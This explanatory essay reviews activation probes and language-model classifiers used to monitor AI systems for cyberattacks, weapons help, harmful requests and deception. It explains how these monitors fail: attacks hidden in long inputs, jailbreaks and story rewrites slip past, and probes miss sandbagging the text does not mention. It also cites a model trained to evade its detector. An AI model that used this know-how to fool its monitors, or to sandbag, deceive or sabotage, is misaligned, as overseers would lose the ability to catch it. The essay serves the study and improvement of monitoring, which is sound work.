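The training set had 3,175 texts, nearly all short, and the test set covered nine kinds of text. The table shows what each kind was used for and how much an error on it counts. An error is a false alarm on a harmless text or a missed attack.

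| Kind of text | In training | Used to set the threshold | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, short | yes | yes | 50 |
| Ordinary coding requests, long | no | no | 50 |
| Harmless security questions, short | yes | no | 2 |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns | yes | no | 2 |
| Attacks, short | yes | yes | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | no | 5 |
| Attacks inside long inputs | no | no | 5 |
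| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | no | no | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | no | no | 5 |

A jailbreak is a way of wording or altering a request to get past a model's safeguards. Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to the short attacks by making fixed changes to the text, such as adding a suffix. For the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative around each attack, and a grader checked that the model's answer was still harmful.

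Kramár and colleagues made the long inputs, which average more than 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to a short request. They left such inputs out of training because the activations did not fit in their machines' memory. The short ordinary requests also differ between stages, since those used to set the threshold have nothing to do with coding and those in the test are all about coding.

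The published test errors match a calculation that first averages the error rates within each weight group:

weighted error = (5 × missed attacks + 2 × false alarms on security questions + 50 × false alarms on ordinary requests) / 57

For the mean-pooled linear probe, the three averages are 58.8%, 9.8% and 0.78%, which give a score of 6.18%. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would miss every attack, cause no false alarms and score 500/57, or 8.8%. Useful monitors therefore score between 0% and 8.8%.

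### How the probes compared with language models

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with three Gemini models prompted to classify the same texts. The table shows some of their results, with the lowest weighted error first.

| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long inputs | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
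| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs too | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe (maximum over windows) | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
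| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 8.63% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in long inputs and 70.48% of the known jailbreaks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments missed 3.03% of the long-input attacks and 2.41% of the jailbreaks. But it missed 42.46% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of those.

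The data are not enough to rank the best probes against the two larger language models, Flash and Pro. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, a variant of the selected probe, outperforms all the language models, but their own table gives it a weighted error of 2.50%, which is better than Flash Lite but worse than Flash and Pro. The error bars are wide, and most of them overlap. For probes they cover the variation between training runs, while for language models they cover the uncertainty from the limited number of test cases.

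The ranking also depends on how heavily the metric weights a missed attack. In an earlier version, the weight was 1 instead of 5, which gives the selected probe an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the probe's threshold is then so high that it misses 70% of the stories. A company might prefer the probe if it worries mainly about annoying its users, but would prefer Flash if it worries mainly about attackers.

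The linear probe may have performed worse than it could have with better training. On a set of public classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. If the same settings weakened the linear probe for cyberattacks, better training might have reduced its errors on short texts, but it could hardly have made an average over 900,000 tokens reliable.

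### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that each score 8, and every harmless token scores −2. In a prompt with 20 harmless tokens around the attack, the average score is (800 − 40)/120, or about 6.3, and the probe raises an alarm. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same attack gives an average of −1.999, compared with −2 for an input with no attack. The averages of harmless texts differ from one another by much more than that, so no threshold can separate inputs that contain the attack from inputs that don't.

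An attention probe has the same problem, because its weights across all tokens add to 1. If each attack token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one (a score 5 higher before the exponential), the 100 attack tokens together get about 1.6% of the total weight in the long input. The attention probe trained only on short texts missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

Dividing the input into 10-token windows and using the highest average score among them solves this problem. The attack's best window averages 8 whether the rest of the input has 20 tokens or 900,000.

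The disadvantage is that a long text has many more chances for a false alarm. If one in 100,000 harmless windows scores above the threshold, and the windows are independent, a text with 12 windows has about a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm, while a text with 90,000 windows has a 59% chance.

Kramár and colleagues trained the ordinary linear probe with mean pooling, then replaced the mean with the maximum of a moving average. The moving average updates with each token and gives the newest token half the weight. The probe now missed only 1.73% of the long attacks and 2.95% of the known jailbreaks, so the direction it had learned with mean pooling could already detect them. But it also raised alarms on 13.55% of long ordinary requests and 75% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations. Its weighted error was about the same as that of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

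The selected probe keeps the maximum and makes each window's score more reliable. A small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ. Each of ten attention heads (separate pairs of learned vectors q and v) then computes a weighted average over every window of 10 tokens, and the probe takes the maximum over windows. For one head and the window that ends at token t, the score is

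mₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with aⱼ proportional to exp(q·yⱼ)

where both sums run over the 10 tokens in the window. A harmless token elsewhere in the input cannot dilute this score, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over tokens.

None of these improved probes is strictly linear. The attention probes, the selected probe and the AlphaEvolve probe pass the activations through a small neural network before scoring them. The linear probe with the moving average scores each token by a weighted sum, but taking the maximum makes the score of the whole text non-linear.

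Another way to cope with long inputs is to train on them. This brought an attention probe's weighted error down to 2.38%, but training took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the system keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at the idea of using a maximum. The search had some advantage over the selected probe's training because it scored candidates partly on long inputs.

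A probe's design affected its test error more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. Keeping the best run instead of the median one lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, with a median of 0.3. Replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

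### Passing the uncertain cases on

In a cascade, a probe classifies the clear cases and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. A text that scores below the lower one passes, a text that scores above the upper one is flagged, and Gemini classifies the texts in between.

The search for good thresholds starts with Gemini classifying every text. It then moves texts to the probe from both ends of the probe's range of scores, where the probe is most reliable. Each step takes texts from whichever end adds less error per Gemini call saved. Sometimes this lowers the error, because the probe correctly classifies texts that Gemini gets wrong.

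A cascade uses roughly the probe's computation plus the language model's computation on the deferred texts. If the texts are of similar length, deferring 8% of them takes the language model about 8% as much computation as processing them all. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. They give the deferred share at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. They also drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which tends to make results look better than they are, though they doubt that this matters with so few settings to choose from. The error bars overlap here too, so the saving in computation is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

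McKenzie and colleagues tested a simpler cascade on high-stakes conversations. They sent the texts whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sending 40% of the texts worked as well as having that model classify all of them without a probe. Even some language models that did worse than the probe improved the result, presumably because they made different mistakes. But a prompted 1-billion-parameter Gemma model made the result much worse, and no cascade did better than running the prompted Llama-3.3-70B on every text.

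### A linear probe for weapons questions

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude include Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained on synthetic examples to recognise harmful exchanges. Anthropic generates these examples using a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a linear probe meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including help that a user obtains through a jailbreak.

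The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 at all layers, joined into one vector per token. A Constitutional Classifier fine-tuned from the same model provided soft labels for training, giving each whole exchange a probability such as 0.9 instead of a yes or no. The original yes-or-no labels worked about equally well. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of the available exchanges, and more data did not improve the probe.

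Labelling a whole exchange causes a problem if the probe has to score the reply while Claude is writing it. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless sentences, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. The opening tokens are positive examples in one exchange and negative examples in the other, so ordinary training would push their score towards a probability of 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

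Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the scores of each token and the 15 before it, which gives a smoothed score z̄ₜ, and they weighted the training error at each position by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

If three positions have smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last one gets more than 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the harmless beginning as harmless with almost no penalty, if it gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, a high-scoring stretch gets nearly all the weight, so training penalises it heavily. This matches how the probe is used, since a single high score is enough to stop the reply. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best.

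The probe from Cunningham and colleagues is linear at every token, unlike the one Kramár and colleagues selected. Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe, but it caused many false alarms when they trained it with an average over tokens and then used it with a maximum. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs with something close to a maximum, which suggests that the mismatch hurt performance more than the linear formula did, although reading every layer may also have helped their probe. Their comparison excluded inputs longer than 20,000 tokens, so it does not show how well a linear probe would work on inputs of 900,000 tokens.

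To compare detectors fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They then ran the detectors on about 7,000 attempts by people Anthropic had invited to break its safeguards. The training data included no attempts by these people. An attempt counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged it.

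With the probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. An attack can also fail because the model gives a harmless reply, so the probe did not necessarily detect 98.6% of harmful replies. It also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers. A probe that flags 0.1% of all conversations can flag a considerably higher share of a chemist's.

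Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe seems to add information that a second text classifier doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues chose each combination's weights on the test set, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

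Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production cascade in which the probe reads every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier also reads the exchange, and the decision is based on 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on would have been refused. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% to computation.

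An earlier cascade, which used a small language model instead of the probe, needed about eight times as much computation and refused slightly less traffic, 0.036%. In nearly 200,000 attempts to break the system that uses the probe, people found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The earlier cascade had five in 569,000 attempts, or between one and two per 200,000. A single weakness is too few to show that the system with the probe is safer.

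### One target and plenty of labels

Each of the three teams targeted one behaviour that a person or a model could already recognise. A language model could recognise high stakes and weapons. Security experts could recognise cyberattacks, and they selected and labelled the short attacks and the harmless security questions.

Labelled data were also plentiful for testing. Kramár and colleagues' test set contained more than 33,000 short ordinary requests, enough to measure false positive rates below 1%, and thousands of disguised attacks.

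## Does the probe detect the behaviour, or something that goes along with it?

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, so it can score well without detecting the behaviour itself. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with a classifier for photographs. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can score perfectly by detecting sand, and may then call a cow on a beach a camel. A feature like sand is called a shortcut, and its link to the label is a spurious correlation. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection won't reveal the shortcut, because those cows stand on grass too.

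A linear probe built from the difference of means puts more weight on whichever feature moves the activation further, even if that feature only accompanies the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour adds 1 to the first component of an activation, and a hostile tone adds 3 to the second. If every positive training example has both and every negative example has neither, their activations are (1, 3) and (0, 0). The difference of means is then (1, 3), and the midpoint threshold is 5. A hostile text without the behaviour has the activation (0, 3) and scores 9, which is a false alarm. A polite text with the behaviour has the activation (1, 0) and scores 1, so the probe misses it. The training data give no reason to prefer the first component, because the behaviour and the tone always occur together.

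### Truth and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on several topics and tested each probe on a topic it had not seen, which looks like a good safeguard against shortcuts. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear ones, on the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The ranges below cover three layers.

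| Topic of the test statements | Accuracy on original statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Accuracy on negated statements after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

In the last column, the training data also included the un-negated statements about the same topic and negated statements about the other topic, but the probes still did only slightly better than guessing.

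A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, or roughly 18% of the time for science facts. The measured accuracy was 37–41%, so negation had some effect on the probes' outputs, but they still misclassified most negated statements.

Training on negated statements as well, as Marks and Tegmark did, can fix this particular fault. *Truth is Universal* (2024) explains the failure with two directions: a general truth direction g, and a second direction h that points from false to true in ordinary statements and from true to false in negated ones. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

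x = c + t·g + t·p·h

where c is everything else. A difference of means fitted to ordinary statements points along g + h. Among negated statements, the true and false activations differ by 2(g − h), so their scores along g + h differ by

2(g − h)·(g + h) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖h‖²)

If g and h are equally long, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones, and if h is longer, it scores the false ones higher. Training on both affirmative and negated statements allows g to be found separately from h. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* is trained this way and reaches 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

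Besides negation, which has been tested, Levinstein and Herrmann list other possible confounders, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Their deeper worry is that training a truth probe requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and among those, truth and general acceptance nearly coincide. Adding disputed statements would separate the two, but the builder would no longer know which labels are right. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about its own truth probes, which generalised well to other datasets but may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

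### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for a related problem, which is that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with probes that label each word's part of speech, using 45 possible tags. Their procedure is:

1. Train the probe on the real tags and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
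2. Give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, and use that tag wherever the word occurs. "Love" might get tag 17 in every sentence, as a noun or as a verb.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the random tags and measure its accuracy in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can do well on the random tags only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network could have memorised most of the real tags, so its accuracy on them is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss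 of accuracy on the real tags.

This is an argument for simple probes, but a highly selective probe can still rely on a shortcut. If a hostile tone goes along with deception in the data, a deception probe that detects only the tone will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will look selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because fixed random tags don't resemble natural language and the best way to predict them is to memorise them.

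A control can also test for a particular shortcut that the builder suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a written chain of thought will help a model reach the answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. A probe that detects only position should score about the same on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. All 50 probes at the layers studied scored higher on the real labels, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. For a deception probe, one could shuffle the labels within each topic or prompt template, but this kind of control checks only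 the shortcuts that the builder has named.

### Taking away the text that gives the answer

The more direct check is to remove the suspected cue and test the probe again. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, did this for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The text in such experiments often reveals the behaviour, for example when a system prompt tells the model to underperform or the model's chain of thought mentions that it is doing so. Filtering out these tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

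They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, the probes for bias had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51, which is about chance, compared with 0.89. Training a model also changes its activations in other ways, so the lack of explicit mentions may not explain the whole drop. But a developer who wants to catch secret sandbagging would also be working with a model that learned the behaviour in training, and with text that doesn't mention it.

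Single words can be enough for a probe to classify a prompt. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. A probe that had only lost its signal would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the edited malicious prompts nearly always ranked below the harmless ones, so the remaining cues must have favoured the wrong label. The result is strong evidence that the probes depended on the removed words, but it is a poor estimate of how they would perform on natural prompts without those words.

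A probe can also respond to the format of a prompt instead of the behaviour. Researchers have trained probes for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it, by comparing benchmark questions with ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the prompts' format and purpose separately and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks.

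### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Instead of removing cues, a tester can write harmless examples that contain them. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. An incident responder analysing malware and a criminal adapting it use much the same vocabulary, so a probe that detects only the topic will treat their requests alike.

Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means probe on each of five open models, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary ones from Alpaca, two widely used public datasets. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. He then applied the probes unchanged to 70 pairs of requests that a language model had drafted and he had reviewed. The requests in each pair are similar in topic and form, but only one asks for something harmful. The table also gives results on a broader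 test combining more AdvBench requests with harmless ones from XSTest, a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
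| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

At the same thresholds, the probes flagged at most 3 of the 250 harmless XSTest requests. Testing on XSTest alone would have made false alarms seem negligible.

The probes put most pairs in the right order but could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 10 and its harmless partner 9, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its partner 5. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using labelled pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was still 23–33%, compared with 50% for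 guessing. Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers, fitted to the same 200 requests, mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests, but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Two classifiers that only count words or fragments of words scored 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so a high score there does not require activations. Their scores fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. The activation probes stayed well above that, so they had picked up more than vocabulary.

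The activations did contain the missing distinction. Schwarz trained new classifiers on the matched pairs for three models, and they reached AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs. But a word-counting classifier trained the same way reached 0.955, so the pairs evidently contain verbal cues of their own, which makes the higher scores less impressive. In a separate check, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94% of his labels but rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form.

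Better training data may solve much of the problem even without matched pairs. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories and corrected for the covariance of the activations, much as Marks and Tegmark do. With thresholds set on separate data, these probes and a close variant caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 13–26% of the harmless ones. He changed the data, the prompt format and the pooling at the same time, so it is unclear which of these helped. On his other sets of pairs, the detection rate fell to 56–91%.

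### Does a harm probe read the request or the refusal?

A model usually refuses harmful requests, so a harm probe can also detect that the model is about to refuse, rather than that the request is harmful. This would make the probe much less useful as a monitor, because developers need one most when the model fails to refuse a harmful request. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested for this problem with 38 ways of reading activations across 15 open models.

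Mishra and colleagues used requests that one model refuses and another answers. Suppose that models A and B disagree about 100 requests, and that their two probes score each request identically because both judge only its wording. If the scores predict A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, they must predict B's with 0.3, because B refused exactly the requests that A answered. The two values therefore add up to 1. If each probe follows its own model's decision, both values are above 0.5. Mishra and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from the sum, which gives zero when the probes share a judgement. The result was 0.45–0.49 when the score was the probability that the model's first word starts a refusal.

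The result depended on which token the activation came from. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor, compares an activation with the average harmful and harmless activations. It scored 0.04 on this measure at the last token of the user's request, so it was nearly independent of the model's decision. At the last token before the reply, it scored 0.23 on the same requests and 0.42 on a second, reworded set.

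Mishra and colleagues measured how many harmful requests each detector catches on the reworded set, which has 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests. The rewording added slang, persuasive framing, jailbreaks or alarming words to make each request look like it belonged to the wrong class. They also treated the model's refusal as a detector. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless requests, and they set every other detector's threshold to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

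| Detector | Harmful requests caught (median over models) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Word-counting classifier | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

A sentence embedding is a vector that another, smaller model computes from the text. The linear probe and the classifiers that used word counts and sentence embeddings each had 2,000 training examples per class.

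The linear probe at the end of the request classifies the request itself, but it catches no more harmful requests than the model's visible refusals do. The best detector in the table detects the model's decision, and it beats the visible refusals partly because it also detects hesitation. Some of its lead is an artefact of how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list, and in an audit of 135 harmful requests that the models had supposedly answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help.

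One harmless request was for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and the detector that reads just before the reply flagged it too. Llama-3-8B answered it, and that detector did not flag it. When a request for help with fake invoices was presented as fraud prevention, Gemma answered, and none of the activation readers that the paper compares on this example flagged it.

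The paper's title is too general for some of its results. On all 15 models, the linear probe withstood persuasive framing better than the embedding classifier, with an AUROC about 0.11 higher. The study's activation monitors also read only a single token, whereas the weapons probe that Cunningham and colleagues built scores every token of an exchange, and its scores did add information to those of a text classifier. The comparison still applies to other probes. A monitor should catch something that the model's own refusals and a text classifier that needs little compute both miss. Every activation monitor in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar data, but a high score there does not show this.

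### What a good score proves

Even a probe without an obvious shortcut may be weak evidence of how the model represents a property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the known result that if a network turns its input into enough random non-linear combinations, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In the paper's simulation, a probe recovered two hidden values almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

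They propose three further tests. The first reverses the probe to measure how much of the variation in the activations the property explains. The second checks whether that share lies in the directions along which the activations vary most. The third trains the probe under one condition and tests it under another.

They applied these tests to image models rather than language models. A linear probe on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the network. When the drawing style changed, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. DINOv3 had clearly learned something about position, but position was far from the main thing its activations represented.

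For monitoring, the third test matters most, because changing the conditions shows whether the probe keeps working when the rest of the activation changes. The first two matter less. A language model represents so many things that no single behaviour will explain much of the variation in its activations, and a probe can still be reliable when it reads a direction that accounts for little of that variation. Another easy check is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the model, which shows how much of the score comes from having thousands of features to choose from.

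### When a correlate is good enough

A probe that detects a correlate of the behaviour can still be a useful alarm, just as a smoke detector warns of fire by detecting smoke, as long as the correlate is present in most cases of the behaviour and rare otherwise.

Suppose a probe meant to detect harmful requests about malware actually detects the topic of malware. It flags 95% of the harmful requests about malware, 90% of the legitimate ones and nothing else. A million requests to a general assistant might include 100 harmful and 1,000 legitimate ones on this topic. The probe would flag 95 of the harmful requests and 900 of the legitimate ones, about 0.1% of the traffic, and a language model could read and sort those. At a security company where half of the requests are legitimate work on malware, the same probe with the same threshold would flag about 450,000 legitimate requests in a million,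 which makes it nearly useless as a filter.

Sometimes detecting the correlate is more useful than detecting the behaviour itself. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may detect what a model believes rather than what is true. This makes them worse at finding factual errors, but the signal predicted when a model would take back a wrong answer. Mishra and colleagues recommend a detector that picks up the coming refusal to anyone who wants an early, low-compute estimate of whether the model will refuse.

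This defence fails if the correlate stops accompanying the behaviour. That can happen by accident when a new group of users arrives, or on purpose when an attacker avoids the telltale words. Training or prompting a model to evade a probe can also make the probe less accurate, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade its detector.

### Wider and narrower than the name

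A probe can detect more than the behaviour it is named for. Schwarz's probes for harmful requests also cover most legitimate work on the same topics, some deception probes flag fiction, and detectors for broad categories of misuse can flag harmless discussion of the subject.

A probe can also detect something narrower than the behaviour. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that a truth probe can detect deception only if deceiving means saying something false. He found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Truth probes can miss plain lies too. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations in which the lie did not come at the end.

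A single probe can make both errors, as the hostile-tone probe does when it flags rude honesty and misses polite deception. Lowering its threshold to catch more polite deception would also flag more rude honesty. The remedy is to add training examples that separate the behaviour from its correlate, here rude honest texts and polite deceptive ones. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues call for such training data in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They tested eight lie-detection probes on models that played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character, so the probes could not use the character to tell the answers apart.

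## Why does one probe cover only one behaviour?

Better training examples can stop a deception probe from reacting to a hostile tone, but they don't make it react to sycophancy or sabotage. This is because the training labels contain no information about those behaviours and, separately, because a linear probe reduces each activation to a single number.

### What the labels leave open

A probe trained without examples of sycophancy may score sycophantic replies high or low, because no sycophantic reply contributes to its training error.

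A probe trained on one behaviour will probably respond weakly to another. Both common fits build the probe direction by adding some training activations and subtracting others. For the difference of means, this follows from the formula. For logistic regression, it follows from the penalty on long weight vectors, because any part of the weight vector at right angles to every training activation would add length without changing any training score. The last-token deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio built had only about 490 training activations, so at least 3,600 of the 4,096 dimensions were at right angles to all of them and got no weight. A behaviour that changed activations only in those dimensions would not change the score.

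The choice of labels can even reverse what a probe detects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person. Because the user then expects false statements, the dataset labels true ones as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked true statements as more dishonest than false ones.

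Giving the positive class a broader name doesn't make a probe detect a broader range of behaviour either. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for "malicious" prompts on two of Google's Gemma 3 models. The probes were 98.8–100% accurate on prompts from the same source as their training data. On harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, they detected between 0% and 34%, and they wrongly flagged 9–21% of harmless prompts from another dataset. The collections differ in wording as well as in the kinds of harm, so the drop has more than one possible cause, but whatever the cause, the probes had learned something much narrower than "malicious".

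### One number along one direction

Suppose a behaviour adds a vector v to an activation. The score of a probe with weight vector w then changes by w·v, which is zero whenever v is at right angles to w, however long v is.

In this invented example, a deception probe has the direction w = (2, 1, 0), and an ordinary reply has the activation (1, 1, 1). The threshold is 5.5, halfway between the ordinary score and the deceptive one.

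| Behaviour | What it adds | New activation | Score: 2x₁ + x₂ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | no |
| Deception | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 8 | yes |
| Sandbagging | (0, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 6) | 3 | no |
| Sycophancy | (1, −2, 0) | (2, −1, 1) | 3 | no |
| Sabotage | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 2, 4) | 6 | yes |

Sandbagging causes the largest change, but only in a component that the probe doesn't use. Sycophancy changes the two components that the probe uses, but the changes cancel out. The probe flags sabotage because the direction for sabotage partly overlaps with the one for deception.

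With three components, the changes that do not affect the score form a plane, and with 4,096 they form a space of 4,095 dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so a shift of length 10 in a random direction changes the score about as much as a shift of 0.16 along the probe direction. Lee and colleagues point out that this weakened an earlier claim that the directions of causally separate concepts in language models are at right angles, since random directions nearly are too.

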